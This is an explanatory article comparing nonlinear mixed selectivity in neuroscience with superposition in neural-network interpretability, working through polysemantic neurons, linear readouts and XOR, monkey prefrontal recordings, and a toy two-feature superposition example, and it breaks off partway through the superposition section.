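# Nonlinear mixed selectivity and superposition as explanations of neurons that respond to many features

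## Background: neurons, features and three kinds of selectivity

Nonlinear mixed selectivity and superposition are two explanations of why many neurons, in brains and in artificial neural networks, respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Mixed selectivity comes from neuroscience, where a neuron is a cell. Superposition comes from interpretability, the study of what the parts of an artificial network do. In that field, a neuron is a unit that adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum.

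In a typical example from neuroscience, experimenters recorded cells in a monkey's prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports flexible behaviour. They showed the monkey two objects, one after the other, and after a delay tested its memory with one of two tasks. In the recognition task, it had to judge whether a new sequence matched the one it had seen. In the recall task, it had to look at the two objects in their original order. One cell fired when object C came first, and more strongly during the recognition task. Another cell preferred objects A and D in second place, but only during recall and only when C came first.

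Some neurons in language models respond to an even odder mix of inputs. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched the Pythia family of language models for neurons that detect compound expressions such as "prime factors". Many neurons looked like near-perfect detectors, but on a much larger body of text they fired on a wide variety of unrelated phrases. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model (70 million parameters) responds to "prime factors" and "International Coven", among other phrases. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in another small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages with which a browser asks for a web page) and Korean text. Image models have such neurons too. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language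 Models* (2026) cites one in the classifier ResNet50 that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars.

Interpretability researchers call these neurons polysemantic and still encounter them in larger models. *NeuronScope* (2026) presents a method for describing such neurons and tests it on models including Llama-3.1-8B, a language model about a hundred times the size of the smallest Pythia. What explains polysemantic neurons, and does the same explanation hold for both the monkey's cell and the language model's unit?

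### Activity space and linear readouts

Both explanations use the same geometry, called activity space, which has one axis per neuron and one point per condition. With three neurons, the activity of the whole group in one condition, such as cue A in task 1, is a single point with three coordinates, and an experiment with four conditions gives four points. The number of axes is called the width of the population. For a language model, the conditions are pieces of text, so there are billions of points.

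A direction in activity space is a set of proportions across neurons. Moving along one neuron's axis changes only that neuron's activity, while moving along a diagonal changes several neurons at once. A direction can therefore carry information that no single neuron carries. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) builds on this by treating a feature, a property of the input such as "the text is in French", as a direction. If features 1 and 2 have directions W₁ and W₂ and are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activity is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂.

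A downstream neuron has to read the activity for it to be used. The simplest model is a linear readout, which multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. With three neurons, the readout is active when w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ exceeds θ, where r is activity, w is weight and θ is the threshold. Geometrically, the threshold is a flat plane through activity space, and the readout responds to points on one side of it. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) deliberately use this simplified model in *Mixed selectivity*, reasoning that a biological neuron is complex enough to do at least this much.

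In a purely linear layer, nothing makes the neuron axes special. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* describes a hypothetical three-dimensional layer that stores "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). If such a layer is linear, rotating all its activity and building the reverse rotation into the weights that read it leaves the network's output exactly the same, although each neuron may now carry a blend of all three properties. What a single neuron represents therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

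An elementwise nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron's value separately, removes this freedom. The ReLU, a standard choice, leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative numbers to zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first moves it to (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and the reverse rotation then returns it to (1, −1). The results differ, so later weights cannot simply undo a rotation that comes before the nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues call the axes along which such a function acts a privileged basis, and they mostly reserve the word "neuron" for those axes.

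An experiment in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports the idea that the function is what matters. In a small network for classifying handwritten digits, the nonlinearity acted along 48 chosen directions in a layer of 24 neurons. After training, the activity clustered around those directions and not around the neuron axes. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a related result about pairs of networks. Suppose a linear map plus a constant shift carries the activity of one network onto that of the other just before a ReLU, and another such map does so at the next layer. Then every neuron axis that the task uses in one network must match an axis in the other, up to rescaling. An axis counts as used only if the inputs push the neuron across its zero point and the next layer reads its output. The proof relies on the kink in the ReLU at zero, which an invertible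 linear map cannot remove.

None of this guarantees that a neuron represents only one thing. For example, two networks could share an axis on which lipstick and wild boars both score highly. Elhage and colleagues treat a privileged basis as the minimum needed for it to make sense to ask what a neuron means, and they find that features often don't align with that basis.

### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

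Neuroscientists classify a neuron by how its response depends on the variables of a task. Tye and colleagues use the example of a stimulus S and a context C, each with two values, 0 and 1, which gives four conditions. A neuron has pure selectivity if its response depends on one variable only. It has linear mixed selectivity if its response is a weighted sum of its responses to several variables. It has nonlinear mixed selectivity if it responds to several variables in a way that no weighted sum of their separate effects reproduces. Tye and colleagues illustrate each kind with a formula, from which the four responses follow:

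| Kind of selectivity | Response | S=0, C=0 | S=0, C=1 | S=1, C=0 | S=1, C=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 1 − S | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear mixed | 1 − (S + C)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Nonlinear mixed | 1 − S×C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The effects of S and C simply add when the responses in the two outer columns have the same total as those in the two middle columns. Both totals are 1 for the pure neuron and for the linear mixed neuron. For the nonlinear mixed neuron, the outer columns total 1 and the middle columns total 2, because S affects its response only when C is 1.

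A circuit of three neurons can produce all three kinds of selectivity. One input neuron signals S and another signals C, each with a strength of 1. The third neuron adds the two signals and responds by the amount the sum exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0, it responds 0, 1, 1 and 2 to neither signal, S alone, C alone and both, which is linear mixed selectivity. With a threshold of 1, it responds 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is nonlinear mixed selectivity. Units in artificial networks work the same way, and Tye and colleagues consider mixing almost unavoidable in them once their inputs carry different signals. They find it less obvious what the mixing is good for.

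Recordings are noisy, so researchers test for selectivity by using regression to predict a neuron's firing rate from the variables they have chosen. One coefficient that differs significantly from zero points to pure selectivity, and several point to linear mixed selectivity. Researchers then add products of the variables, such as S×C. If the larger model predicts significantly better on trials held back from the fitting, the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity. The neuroscientists who analysed the monkey cell classed it as nonlinear. Its mixing would have been linear if the recognition task had raised its response to every first object by the same amount.

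The distinction also appears in activity space. Tye and colleagues take two purely selective neurons, one for S and one for C, and add a third. If the third neuron has pure or linear mixed selectivity, the population's responses to the four conditions lie in a plane and form a rectangle. If it responds as 1 − S×C, the responses form a tetrahedron. The population's representational dimensionality is the number of axes needed to place the responses to all conditions, which is two for the rectangle and three for the tetrahedron.

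### One observation, two explanations

A neuron is called polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated features. The term does not imply a particular cause, and researchers have proposed two main explanations.

On the nonlinear mixed selectivity explanation, neurons respond to many features because this helps a linear readout. Neurons that each combine variables nonlinearly in a different way raise the dimensionality of the population's activity, so the readout can separate the conditions in more ways and perform more tasks.

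In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, so individual neurons help represent many features. The errors that overlapping features cause in one another, called interference, seldom do much harm because features are sparse, meaning each is absent on most inputs.

Elhage and colleagues call superposition "one explanation" of polysemantic neurons, and Bricken and colleagues call it "one potential cause". Gurnee and colleagues go further and describe polysemanticity as a consequence of superposition. They argue that if a layer responds to far more features than it has neurons, its neurons must respond to more than one feature each on average. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small example.

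Bricken and colleagues consider a model with one neuron that is either on or off. The text contains four features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together and are equally common, and each calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly after A and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two unrelated features, even though the model stores nothing along overlapping directions. Bricken and colleagues arrived at this example after trying to train networks without superposition and finding that individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

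The literature is imprecise about whether the two explanations concern the same phenomenon. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare the methods of neuroscience and interpretability, introduce mixed selectivity as "a similar notion" to polysemanticity. They also note that theorists in neuroscience value the flexibility that mixing gives a population of neurons, while interpretability researchers see it as an obstacle and build tools to take features out of superposition. Gurnee and colleagues instead liken superposition to sparse coding in the brain, in which a small subset of cells encodes each feature of a stimulus.

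### How many features a neuron has depends on the variables

Whether a neuron is called mixed or polysemantic depends on what the analyst counts as one feature. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to praise both in an email and in speech. If an analyst treats written and spoken praise as two variables, the neuron's response adds the two, which is linear mixed selectivity. If the analyst instead measures the total amount of praise in any form, the same response is pure selectivity. Tye and colleagues accept both descriptions as valid.

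The nonlinear label also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose a neuron responds with 1 to written praise, spoken praise or both together, and with 0 to neither. Its responses to both and to neither add up to 1, while its responses to each kind alone add up to 2. These sums would be equal if the two variables combined linearly, so the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity for written and spoken praise. But it has pure selectivity for the single variable "any praise at all". An analyst can treat any conjunction, such as "object C came first and the task is recognition", as a single variable, and a cell that responded only to that combination would then be purely selective. The label is therefore informative only if the analyst has an independent reason for choosing those variables.

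Gurnee and colleagues met the same difficulty in language models, where they found neurons that seemed to represent particular kinds of athlete. When they averaged each neuron's activity over every entry in the model's vocabulary, most of these neurons responded to anything related to the sport, including athletes' names, and the hockey neuron looked more like a neuron for Canada. The choice of examples matters as much as the choice of variables. For neuron 111, which responds to "prime factors", sixteen of the twenty strongest responses in ten billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) came from German words beginning "Schönhe". Someone who read only those twenty examples would probably have concluded that the neuron responds to a single feature.

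There is no firm definition of "feature". Gurnee and colleagues use the word for a property of the input that most people would recognise. Elhage and colleagues lean towards defining it as a property that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, but they don't commit to this. The two definitions can give different counts of the features a neuron responds to, because a large network may well have neurons for properties that nobody has named.

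Some properties of a population don't depend on these choices. Relabeling the conditions doesn't move the points in activity space, so the responses to written and spoken praise have the same dimensionality under either description. That dimensionality does depend on which conditions the experimenter tested. Nonlinear mixing shows up in a population as dimensionality greater than the number of variables, so detecting it this way still depends on how the analyst counts the variables.

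## The case for mixed selectivity: more tasks for a simple readout

Neuroscientists who study mixed selectivity care about dimensionality because it limits what a downstream neuron can do. A population can carry all the information an animal needs in a form that a simple readout can't use. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, give the example of the retina, which contains all the information that vision requires, though only complex circuits such as the visual system can extract it. They therefore judge a population by what a linear readout can extract from it. By this standard, they argue, a brain made of highly specialised neurons could learn only a few simple tasks.

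### A task that specialised neurons cannot support

Tye and colleagues illustrate the argument with mice, which learn from one another what is safe to eat. A mouse smells an unfamiliar fruit on another mouse's breath, either banana (C = 0) or strawberry (C = 1). Later it finds a banana (S = 0) or a strawberry (S = 1), and it should eat the fruit only if it matches the smell. A readout that triggers eating must therefore respond only when S and C are equal. This is a form of the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, in which the answer depends on whether two variables differ, so knowing only one of them doesn't help.

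Suppose the readout receives input from three neurons whose responses are S, C and 1 − S. The table lists their responses in the four conditions. It also lists the responses of a fourth neuron, 1 − S×C, and the sum that a readout could compute if it received input from that neuron too.

| Response | S=0, C=0 (match) | S=0, C=1 | S=1, C=0 | S=1, C=1 (match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
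| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 − S | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 − S×C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S + C + 2(1 − S×C) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

With S, C and 1 − S, the four points form a flat rectangle, and the two matching conditions sit at opposite corners. The diagonals of a rectangle cross, so no plane can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. The same conclusion follows from the weights. For any weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the readout's sums for the two matching conditions add up to w₁ + w₂ + w₃, and so do its sums for the two mismatching ones. To respond only to matches, the readout would need the first total to exceed twice its threshold and the second not to, which is impossible because the totals are equal. Replacing 1 − S with a linear mixed neuron would not help, because its responses to the two pairs of conditions also have equal totals.

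If the third neuron instead responds as 1 − S×C, the rectangle becomes a tetrahedron. With weights of 1, 1 and 2, the readout's sum is 2 for both matches and 3 for both mismatches, so a readout with a threshold of 2.5 responds to mismatches. Reversing the signs of the weights and the threshold makes it respond to matches.

The tetrahedron allows all 16 ways of assigning 0 or 1 to the four conditions. Let f₀₀, f₀₁, f₁₀ and f₁₁ be the desired outputs, where the first subscript is S and the second is C. The weights f₁₀ − f₀₀, f₀₁ − f₀₀ and f₁₀ + f₀₁ − f₀₀ − f₁₁, plus a constant of f₁₁ − f₁₀ − f₀₁ + 2f₀₀, produce exactly those outputs. A readout can include the constant in its threshold. The rectangle allows 14 of the 16 assignments, all except XOR and its reverse.

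### Why the number of tasks grows exponentially

Failing on two groupings out of 16 may not seem like much. But as variables are added, the groupings that specialised neurons can support become a tiny minority. Mathematicians have counted how many groupings a linear readout can implement when its inputs are purely selective neurons for V two-valued variables:

| Variables | Conditions | Possible groupings | Groupings a readout can implement from pure neurons | Share |
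|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 104 | 41% |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | 94,572 | 0.002% |

The number of groupings a readout can implement grows exponentially with the number of dimensions the responses span. If a readout can implement every grouping of a set of conditions, it can still do so after the addition of a condition whose point lies outside the flat space containing the others. Along some direction in activity space, all the old points have the same value and the new point has a different one. By putting weight on that direction and adjusting the threshold, the readout can place the new point on either side without changing how the old ones are grouped. Each old grouping therefore yields two new ones, so if the responses span d dimensions, a readout can implement at least 2^(d+1) groupings.

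Nonlinear mixing alone does not guarantee that a population's responses span many dimensions. With three two-valued variables, the eight conditions can span at most seven dimensions, and purely selective neurons supply three. A hundred neurons that all respond as 1 − S×C add only one more. Supplying all four missing dimensions requires neurons that mix different combinations of the variables. Fusi and colleagues and Tye and colleagues therefore both require diversity as well as nonlinear mixing. Tye and colleagues add that diverse responses can still have structure, since in some recordings groups of neurons tend to respond in similar ways.

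Few animals need to perform every possible grouping, but Tye and colleagues argue that supporting many of them is useful because a population may be unable to specialize in advance for the task it will have to support, either because it receives no detailed error signal or because the animal must switch between many tasks. If the population's responses already support most groupings, learning a new task requires changing only the readout weights. Even the simple perceptron rule, which adjusts each weight in proportion to its input whenever the output is wrong, can find the new weights.

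This argument applies differently to a network trained on a single task. Such a network may need some neurons that mix variables nonlinearly, but only those the task requires. Tye and colleagues point out that its activity can then remain fairly low-dimensional, even if the task is complex. High-dimensional activity is most useful when future tasks are uncertain.

### From Rosenblatt's random layer to reservoir networks

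The idea is older than the term "mixed selectivity". Tye and colleagues trace it to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early learning machine he described in a 1962 book. The original perceptron had an intermediate layer of neurons with random connections between the inputs and the trainable readout. These neurons mixed the inputs, which allowed the readout to separate patterns that it otherwise could not. The simplified perceptron of later textbooks, which has no such layer, cannot solve XOR.

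Random connections work because they easily produce nonlinear mixing. An on/off neuron that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of S and C can have 14 response patterns, the same 14 groupings as before. Two are constant and four depend on S or C alone. The other eight show nonlinear mixed selectivity because the neuron responds to exactly one condition or to all but one. A layer with varied weights and thresholds will therefore contain many such neurons without training.

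Support vector machines, a family of classifiers from the 1990s, use the same principle without building the layer. A function called a kernel computes the similarity two inputs would have if they were first mapped into a space with more dimensions. For inputs (x₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂), one such function is (1 + x₁y₁ + x₂y₂)². Its expansion includes the term 2(x₁x₂)(y₁y₂), which is what an extra neuron contributes to the similarity if its activity is proportional to the product of an input's two values. A linear boundary in that larger space can solve XOR. Tye and colleagues describe the machine as equivalent to a network with a very large intermediate layer of nonlinear units.

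Reservoir networks, including echo state networks and liquid state machines, apply the idea to inputs that arrive over time. A reservoir is a recurrent network, one whose neurons feed back onto one another. Its connections are usually random and fixed, and training changes only the readout. Each new input mixes nonlinearly with activity left over from earlier ones, so the reservoir's state depends on combinations of past and present inputs. According to Fusi and colleagues, such networks can solve complex tasks that need short-term memory.

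Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and two other researchers explicitly linked this history to neuroscience in 2010, when they studied recurrent networks that switch between task rules. The next state of such a network depends on both its current state and its input, so the same input must lead to different states under different rules. This raises the XOR problem again, and the researchers solved it with neurons that mix state and input at random. Biological circuits may also use random mixing. Fusi and colleagues cite a study of fruit flies suggesting that random connections expand the dimensionality of smell signals on their way to neurons called Kenyon cells.

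### The test in monkey prefrontal cortex

Theory shows that diverse nonlinear mixing would be useful, but not that brains have enough of it. To check this, Fusi and colleagues used the monkey recordings in which one cell preferred object C as the first object. The two monkeys saw one object from a set of four, then a second from the remaining three, in either a recognition or a recall task, giving 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions. Of the 237 lateral prefrontal neurons analysed, most were selective for at least one of the three variables (first object, second object and task), and many showed nonlinear mixed selectivity.

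The team first asked whether the population held information that individual cells appeared to lack. Neuroscientists usually call a cell selective for task type if its average response differs between the two tasks. The team removed this classical selectivity from every cell by adding noise that made the two averages equal but preserved differences between individual conditions. It then trained a decoder to identify the task from the activity of all the cells. Accuracy was at chance early in the trial, but rose towards the level reached with the original responses as the monkey saw more objects and the number of conditions grew. Accuracy also rose with the number of neurons. Results were similar for the identities of the first and second objects.

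This experiment shows that information can be spread across a population, but it is less informative about how easily a single neuron could read it. If every cell has exactly the same average response in both tasks, so does every weighted sum of the cells. No single linear readout can then put all the conditions of one task above its threshold and all those of the other below, for the same reason that it cannot compute XOR when the responses form a rectangle. The case for simple readouts therefore rests on the unaltered recordings.

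There, the team estimated how many groupings of the conditions a linear classifier could implement. The 24 conditions can be grouped in 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, ways. Random variation from trial to trial can push the points of a flat arrangement out of their plane and make an impossible grouping look possible. Such a separation will fail on new trials, so the team counted only groupings that a classifier could perform on trials it had not been trained on. It then converted the number of groupings N into a dimensionality d, using d = log₂ N.

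This measure is one higher than the geometric dimension because a readout can also adjust its threshold. The tetrahedron has three geometric dimensions, but its 16 groupings give log₂ 16 = 4. For the same reason, the maximum for 24 conditions is 24, not 23. Purely selective neurons can supply at most three dimensions for the first object, three for the second and one for the task, plus one for the threshold, for a total of eight.

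During the delay after the first object, when there were only eight conditions, the estimated dimensionality rose to the maximum of 8 as the team included more neurons. During the delay after the second object, it rose to 24, so a linear readout could perform any two-way classification of the conditions. Simulated populations of purely selective neurons with matching noise stayed below 8 dimensions, equivalent to fewer than 256 such classifications.

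High dimensionality alone doesn't prove diverse mixing, because a population in which each cell responded to just one of the 24 conditions would also reach the maximum dimensionality. The team ruled out this explanation by showing that many cells were active in each condition and that the most selective responses contributed little to the dimensionality.

#### How far the resampling goes

The team needed more neurons than it had recorded, so it made extra ones by relabelling the objects. For example, a cell's responses to A, B, C and D could become a new cell's responses to B, D, A and C. Every point beyond 237 neurons on its curves depends on this resampling.

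Relabelling can't turn additive responses into nonlinear mixing, because effects of two objects and a task that add up will still add up when the objects have different names. But it can increase diversity, since a cell that responds only when C comes first during recognition gives rise to similar cells for A, B and D. The team checked that resampling did not introduce artificial dimensions. Even so, the full figure of 24 describes a larger population, including cells nobody recorded, and rests on the assumption that preferences for different objects are equally common in it. The comparison with pure selectivity is more secure, because relabelling cannot take a purely selective population above eight dimensions.

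The analysis also combined cells recorded at different times, treating them as if they had been active together, which leaves out correlations between cells on individual trials. The team found that these correlations made little difference to decoding accuracy.

#### Dimensionality collapses when monkeys make mistakes

If animals use high dimensionality, it should fall when they make mistakes. The monkeys made enough errors to test this only in the recall task, not in recognition. The analysis used 121 neurons with enough error trials and nearly equal numbers of correct and error trials. On correct trials, dimensionality came close to 12, the maximum for the task's 12 conditions. On error trials, it dropped significantly.

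A decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects as accurately on error trials as on other correct trials, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten them. The team then split each neuron's response into the part that a linear mixture could explain and the nonlinear remainder. The difference in dimensionality between correct and error trials remained when they subtracted the linear part but disappeared when they subtracted the nonlinear part. Changes in average firing rate, single-cell variability and the share of active neurons did not explain the drop. Fusi and colleagues note that dimensionality also falls on error trials in rodents.

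The team concluded that downstream neurons need nonlinear mixing to produce the right response. The results fit this explanation but are correlational. A lapse of attention could disrupt the mixing and separately cause the error. The team suggested that variation in signals outside the experimenters' control might weaken the mixing on some trials. Its estimate also covers all possible groupings, but recall depends on only some of them, so a lower total does not show that the monkey lost the groupings it needed. To establish cause, an experiment would have to change the nonlinear part of the population's activity directly without changing the information about the objects.

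### What mixing costs

#### Discrimination against generalization

The same geometry that separates conditions can prevent a readout from generalising to new ones. Suppose a readout learns to tell strawberry (S = 1) from banana (S = 0) only in context C = 1. It uses a simple rule, weighting each neuron by its response to strawberry minus its response to banana and putting the threshold halfway between the weighted sums for the two fruits. With the neurons S, C and 1 − S, the weights are 1, 0 and −1, and the threshold is 0. In the untrained context C = 0, the weighted sum is 1 for strawberry and −1 for banana, so the readout classifies both correctly.

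With 1 − S×C as the third neuron, the weights and threshold are the same, but the strawberry in context 0 gives a sum of exactly 0, so the readout can't classify it. With four neurons that each respond to a single condition, both fruits give a sum of 0 in the untrained context, so nothing the readout learned carries over.

In *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*, Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) define discrimination as responding differently to similar inputs, and generalization as responding consistently to noisy versions of the same input. They conclude that the balance between the two depends on activity density, the share of conditions that drive a neuron.

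A calculation for a layer of on/off neurons with random, normally distributed weights shows how density can have this effect. For two input patterns with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the correlation between the resulting activity patterns is 0.59 if each neuron responds to half of all inputs, 0.51 if each responds to a tenth, and 0.37 if each responds to a hundredth. Lower density therefore makes the responses to similar inputs easier to tell apart. This helps if the inputs require different responses, such as the same cue under two rules, but hurts if they are two noisy views of one object.

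More recent work treats the trade-off as established. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, for example, associates random nonlinear mixing with high discriminability and low generalizability. Fusi and colleagues accept that low dimensionality is sometimes better. If an animal must judge which ear receives the louder sound, only the difference between the two intensities matters. A readout trained on a few noisy examples can mistake irrelevant variation for signal, so discarding everything except the difference helps it generalize. Fusi and colleagues suggest that the brain first removes what is irrelevant and then expands the dimensionality of what remains. They also cite theoretical work in which random connections raised dimensionality without compromising generalization. The trade-off is therefore a reason to limit mixing rather than avoid it.

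#### Too many combinations

Full mixing also requires many neurons. V two-valued variables give 2ⱽ conditions, and the dimensionality cannot exceed the number of neurons. For 20 variables, a population would need 2²⁰ neurons, or about a million, to reach the maximum dimensionality. Full mixing thus uses far more neurons than there are variables, whereas superposition represents more features than there are dimensions.

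Tye and colleagues reply that real tasks seldom require every variable to be mixed with every other. If 20 variables divide into two tasks that use ten each, the population needs 2¹⁰ neurons for each task, or 2,048 in total. If they divide into ten tasks that use two each, it needs only 40. The saving depends on tasks dividing the variables this way, since a population that never mixes variables from different tasks can't support a decision that depends on variables from more than one task.

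A population can need even fewer neurons if it selects only the variables it currently needs, which Tye and colleagues call gating. They describe a network with four inputs, x, y, z and w, that must solve XOR for x and y in one context and for z and w in another. Three intermediate units are enough for one pair, and the network can reuse them for the other with a context signal that silences whichever pair is irrelevant.

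Tye and colleagues propose two ways a brain might do this beyond its fixed wiring. Rhythmic electrical activity could make a chosen group of neurons more likely to fire together, so that a downstream neuron combines their signals. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that alter how easily neurons fire, could favour cells with the right receptors. As an example of a selective effect, they cite a study in which dopamine amplified information about unpleasant events, but not pleasant ones, in prefrontal neurons that project to one region of the brainstem. The study shows that a chemical signal can favour one kind of information, but not that it changes which variables a population mixes, so gating is still more a plausible solution than a demonstrated one.

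#### Noise and lost identities

Complex mixing may also be fragile. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* reports simulations that added increasing noise to a reservoir's input. The more variables a unit's selectivity combined, the faster that selectivity disappeared, and the model's performance fell along with its mixed selectivity. The team behind the monkey experiment similarly argued, on theoretical grounds, that neurons with strong nonlinear mixing are more sensitive to irrelevant signals than purely selective ones. This would explain why object identity could still be decoded on error trials while dimensionality collapsed.

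Mixing can also make it harder to recover what was mixed. *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli* (2015) analyses how neurons respond when several objects appear together. Experiments suggest that this response is often a linear or nonlinear combination of the responses to each object alone. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, some of the combination rules seen in the cortex severely reduce the brain's ability to decode the individual objects, usually more than even a large reduction in the strength of the neurons' responses would.

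If every neuron in a population responds to the sum S + C, the conditions S = 0, C = 1 and S = 1, C = 0 produce identical activity, and no readout of any kind can tell them apart. The problem is a lack of diversity, because adding a neuron that responds to S alone would solve it. Whether mixing hides the separate stimuli therefore depends on how neurons mix them and how much the mixing rule varies across the population.

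### Fewer errors, even without a linear readout

The advantage of mixing does not depend entirely on linear readouts. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) show in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* that mixed codes can make fewer errors than unmixed codes in the presence of noise, even when the decoder is the best possible one, linear or not. This matters because real neurons may be more powerful than linear readouts. Their branching inputs, called dendrites, can perform nonlinear operations, so a neuron might solve XOR on its own.

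Their model describes each stimulus by K features, each of which takes one of n values. A code of order O has one neuron for every combination of O feature values. With shape (square or triangle) and colour (red or blue), a code of order 1 has a neuron for each shape and each colour. A code of order 2 has a neuron for each combination, such as "red square". Three formulas describe a code, where the binomial coefficient C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a:

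- The number of neurons is C(K, O) × nᴼ.
- The number of neurons active for each stimulus is C(K, O), which is also the code's energy if every active neuron responds with a strength of 1.
- The squared distance between the two most similar activity patterns is 2 × C(K − 1, O − 1).

Dividing the squared distance by the energy gives 2O/K. Therefore, for the same energy, a higher order places the most similar patterns further apart, so noise is less likely to turn one into another.

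In the example with two shapes and two colours, both codes use four neurons. Two neurons are active for each stimulus in the pure code, but only one is in the mixed code, so that neuron can respond more strongly at the same energy. Suppose each activity pattern has a length of four times the noise in a single neuron. The nearest patterns are then 4 noise units apart in the pure code and about 5.7 in the mixed code. Johnston and colleagues derive an approximation for the error rate, which gives about 4.5% for the pure code and 0.7% for the mixed code. The ratio between these rates grows as the noise falls, and for larger sets of stimuli they find that the best mixed code makes several orders of magnitude fewer errors.

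The mixed code keeps its advantage when the decoder needs only one of the two features. In the same example, the chance of getting the shape wrong is about 2.3% with the pure code and 0.5% with the mixed one. The finding that mixing can hide individual objects assumes a different kind of mixing. Johnston and colleagues give the population a neuron for every combination, so no two stimuli share a pattern, whereas the combination rules that damage decoding don't guarantee this.

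A code of intermediate order, in which each neuron mixes only some of the features, also needs fewer neurons than full mixing. For 20 two-valued features, mixing in pairs takes C(20, 2) × 4 = 760 neurons and mixing in threes takes 9,120, while full mixing takes about a million. The pairwise code still lets a linear readout solve XOR for any two features. Johnston and colleagues find that some intermediate order is often best when they count the energy used to keep neurons alive as well as the energy used for firing. Mixed codes still outperform pure ones if the total energy budget is at least n²K² in their model's units.

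Johnston and colleagues also describe limits to this benefit. In a fully mixed code, every pattern is equally far from every other, so an error can turn one stimulus into any other. This matters little when confusing a hat with a sock is no worse than confusing it with a glove, but it matters when the stimulus is an angle, because a small error is then better than a large one. Under mean squared error, pure codes and less mixed codes do better when little energy is available. Neurons that each respond to a range of neighbouring values reduce this problem, though they make errors more frequent. If noise replaces a feature's value with an arbitrary other value before mixing, some highly mixed codes make more errors than less mixed ones.

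Johnston and colleagues looked for signs of this advantage in the lateral intraparietal area, a region of monkey cortex involved in decisions and eye movements. The monkeys had to remember the category of a moving pattern and compare it with a second pattern. During the delay, they sometimes had to make an eye movement unrelated to the category. Of 61 neurons analysed, 40 responded significantly to the category or the eye movement alone and 31 to a combination of the two, with some neurons in both groups. Because the task never required a decision based on the combination, Johnston and colleagues argue that mixing probably helps make coding reliable in general, in addition to supporting flexible readouts.

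The recordings support the claim that neurons mix features even when the current task doesn't need it. It is harder to establish why they do so, since Johnston and colleagues also note that the ordinary nonlinearity of neurons and random connections produce mixed selectivity without fine tuning. The neurons might mix category and eye movement because it reduces errors, because tasks outside the laboratory require the combination, or because their inputs happen to converge.

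## The case for superposition: more features than neurons

Full mixing needs a surplus of neurons, but superposition applies when a network could use many more features than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues also assume that features are sparse and that some matter more than others to the network's task. They note that language models have learned facts about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the researchers, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for one such person would be inactive almost all the time. If many rare features shared the same neurons, a small network could behave like a noisy version of a much larger one, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that trained networks do this.

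### Two features in one neuron

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, in which one neuron has to carry two features, f₁ and f₂. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0). The first raises the neuron's activity and the second lowers it, so h = f₁ − f₂. The neuron is linear here, so its activity can be negative.

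Two downstream units receive this activity. One applies a ReLU to h and the other applies it to −h. If only f₁ is present, h is 1 and the units output 1 and 0. If only f₂ is present, h is −1 and they output 0 and 1. If neither is present, both output 0. They fail only when both features are present, because the two effects cancel and h is 0, the same as when neither is present.

R² measures how well a decoder recovers a feature, with 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average. The ReLU decoder is wrong by 1 on a share p² of inputs, and the variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so R² = 1 − p/(1 − p). R² is therefore 0.75 if each feature is present on 20% of inputs, 0.95 if each is present on 5%, and 0.99 if each is present on 1%.

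A linear decoder, which multiplies h by one constant and adds another, can reach an R² of at most one half, however rare the features are. The two features contribute equally to the variance of h, so f₁ accounts for only half of it. The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2, which gives about ½ instead of 1 when only f₁ is present, and about −½ instead of 0 when only f₂ is.

In this section, a linear decoder outputs a weighted sum plus a constant. This meaning of "linear" is narrower than the one in the case for mixed selectivity. A linear readout in that broader sense could compare h with a threshold of ½ and correctly detect f₁ in three of the four cases, but the threshold is nonlinear.

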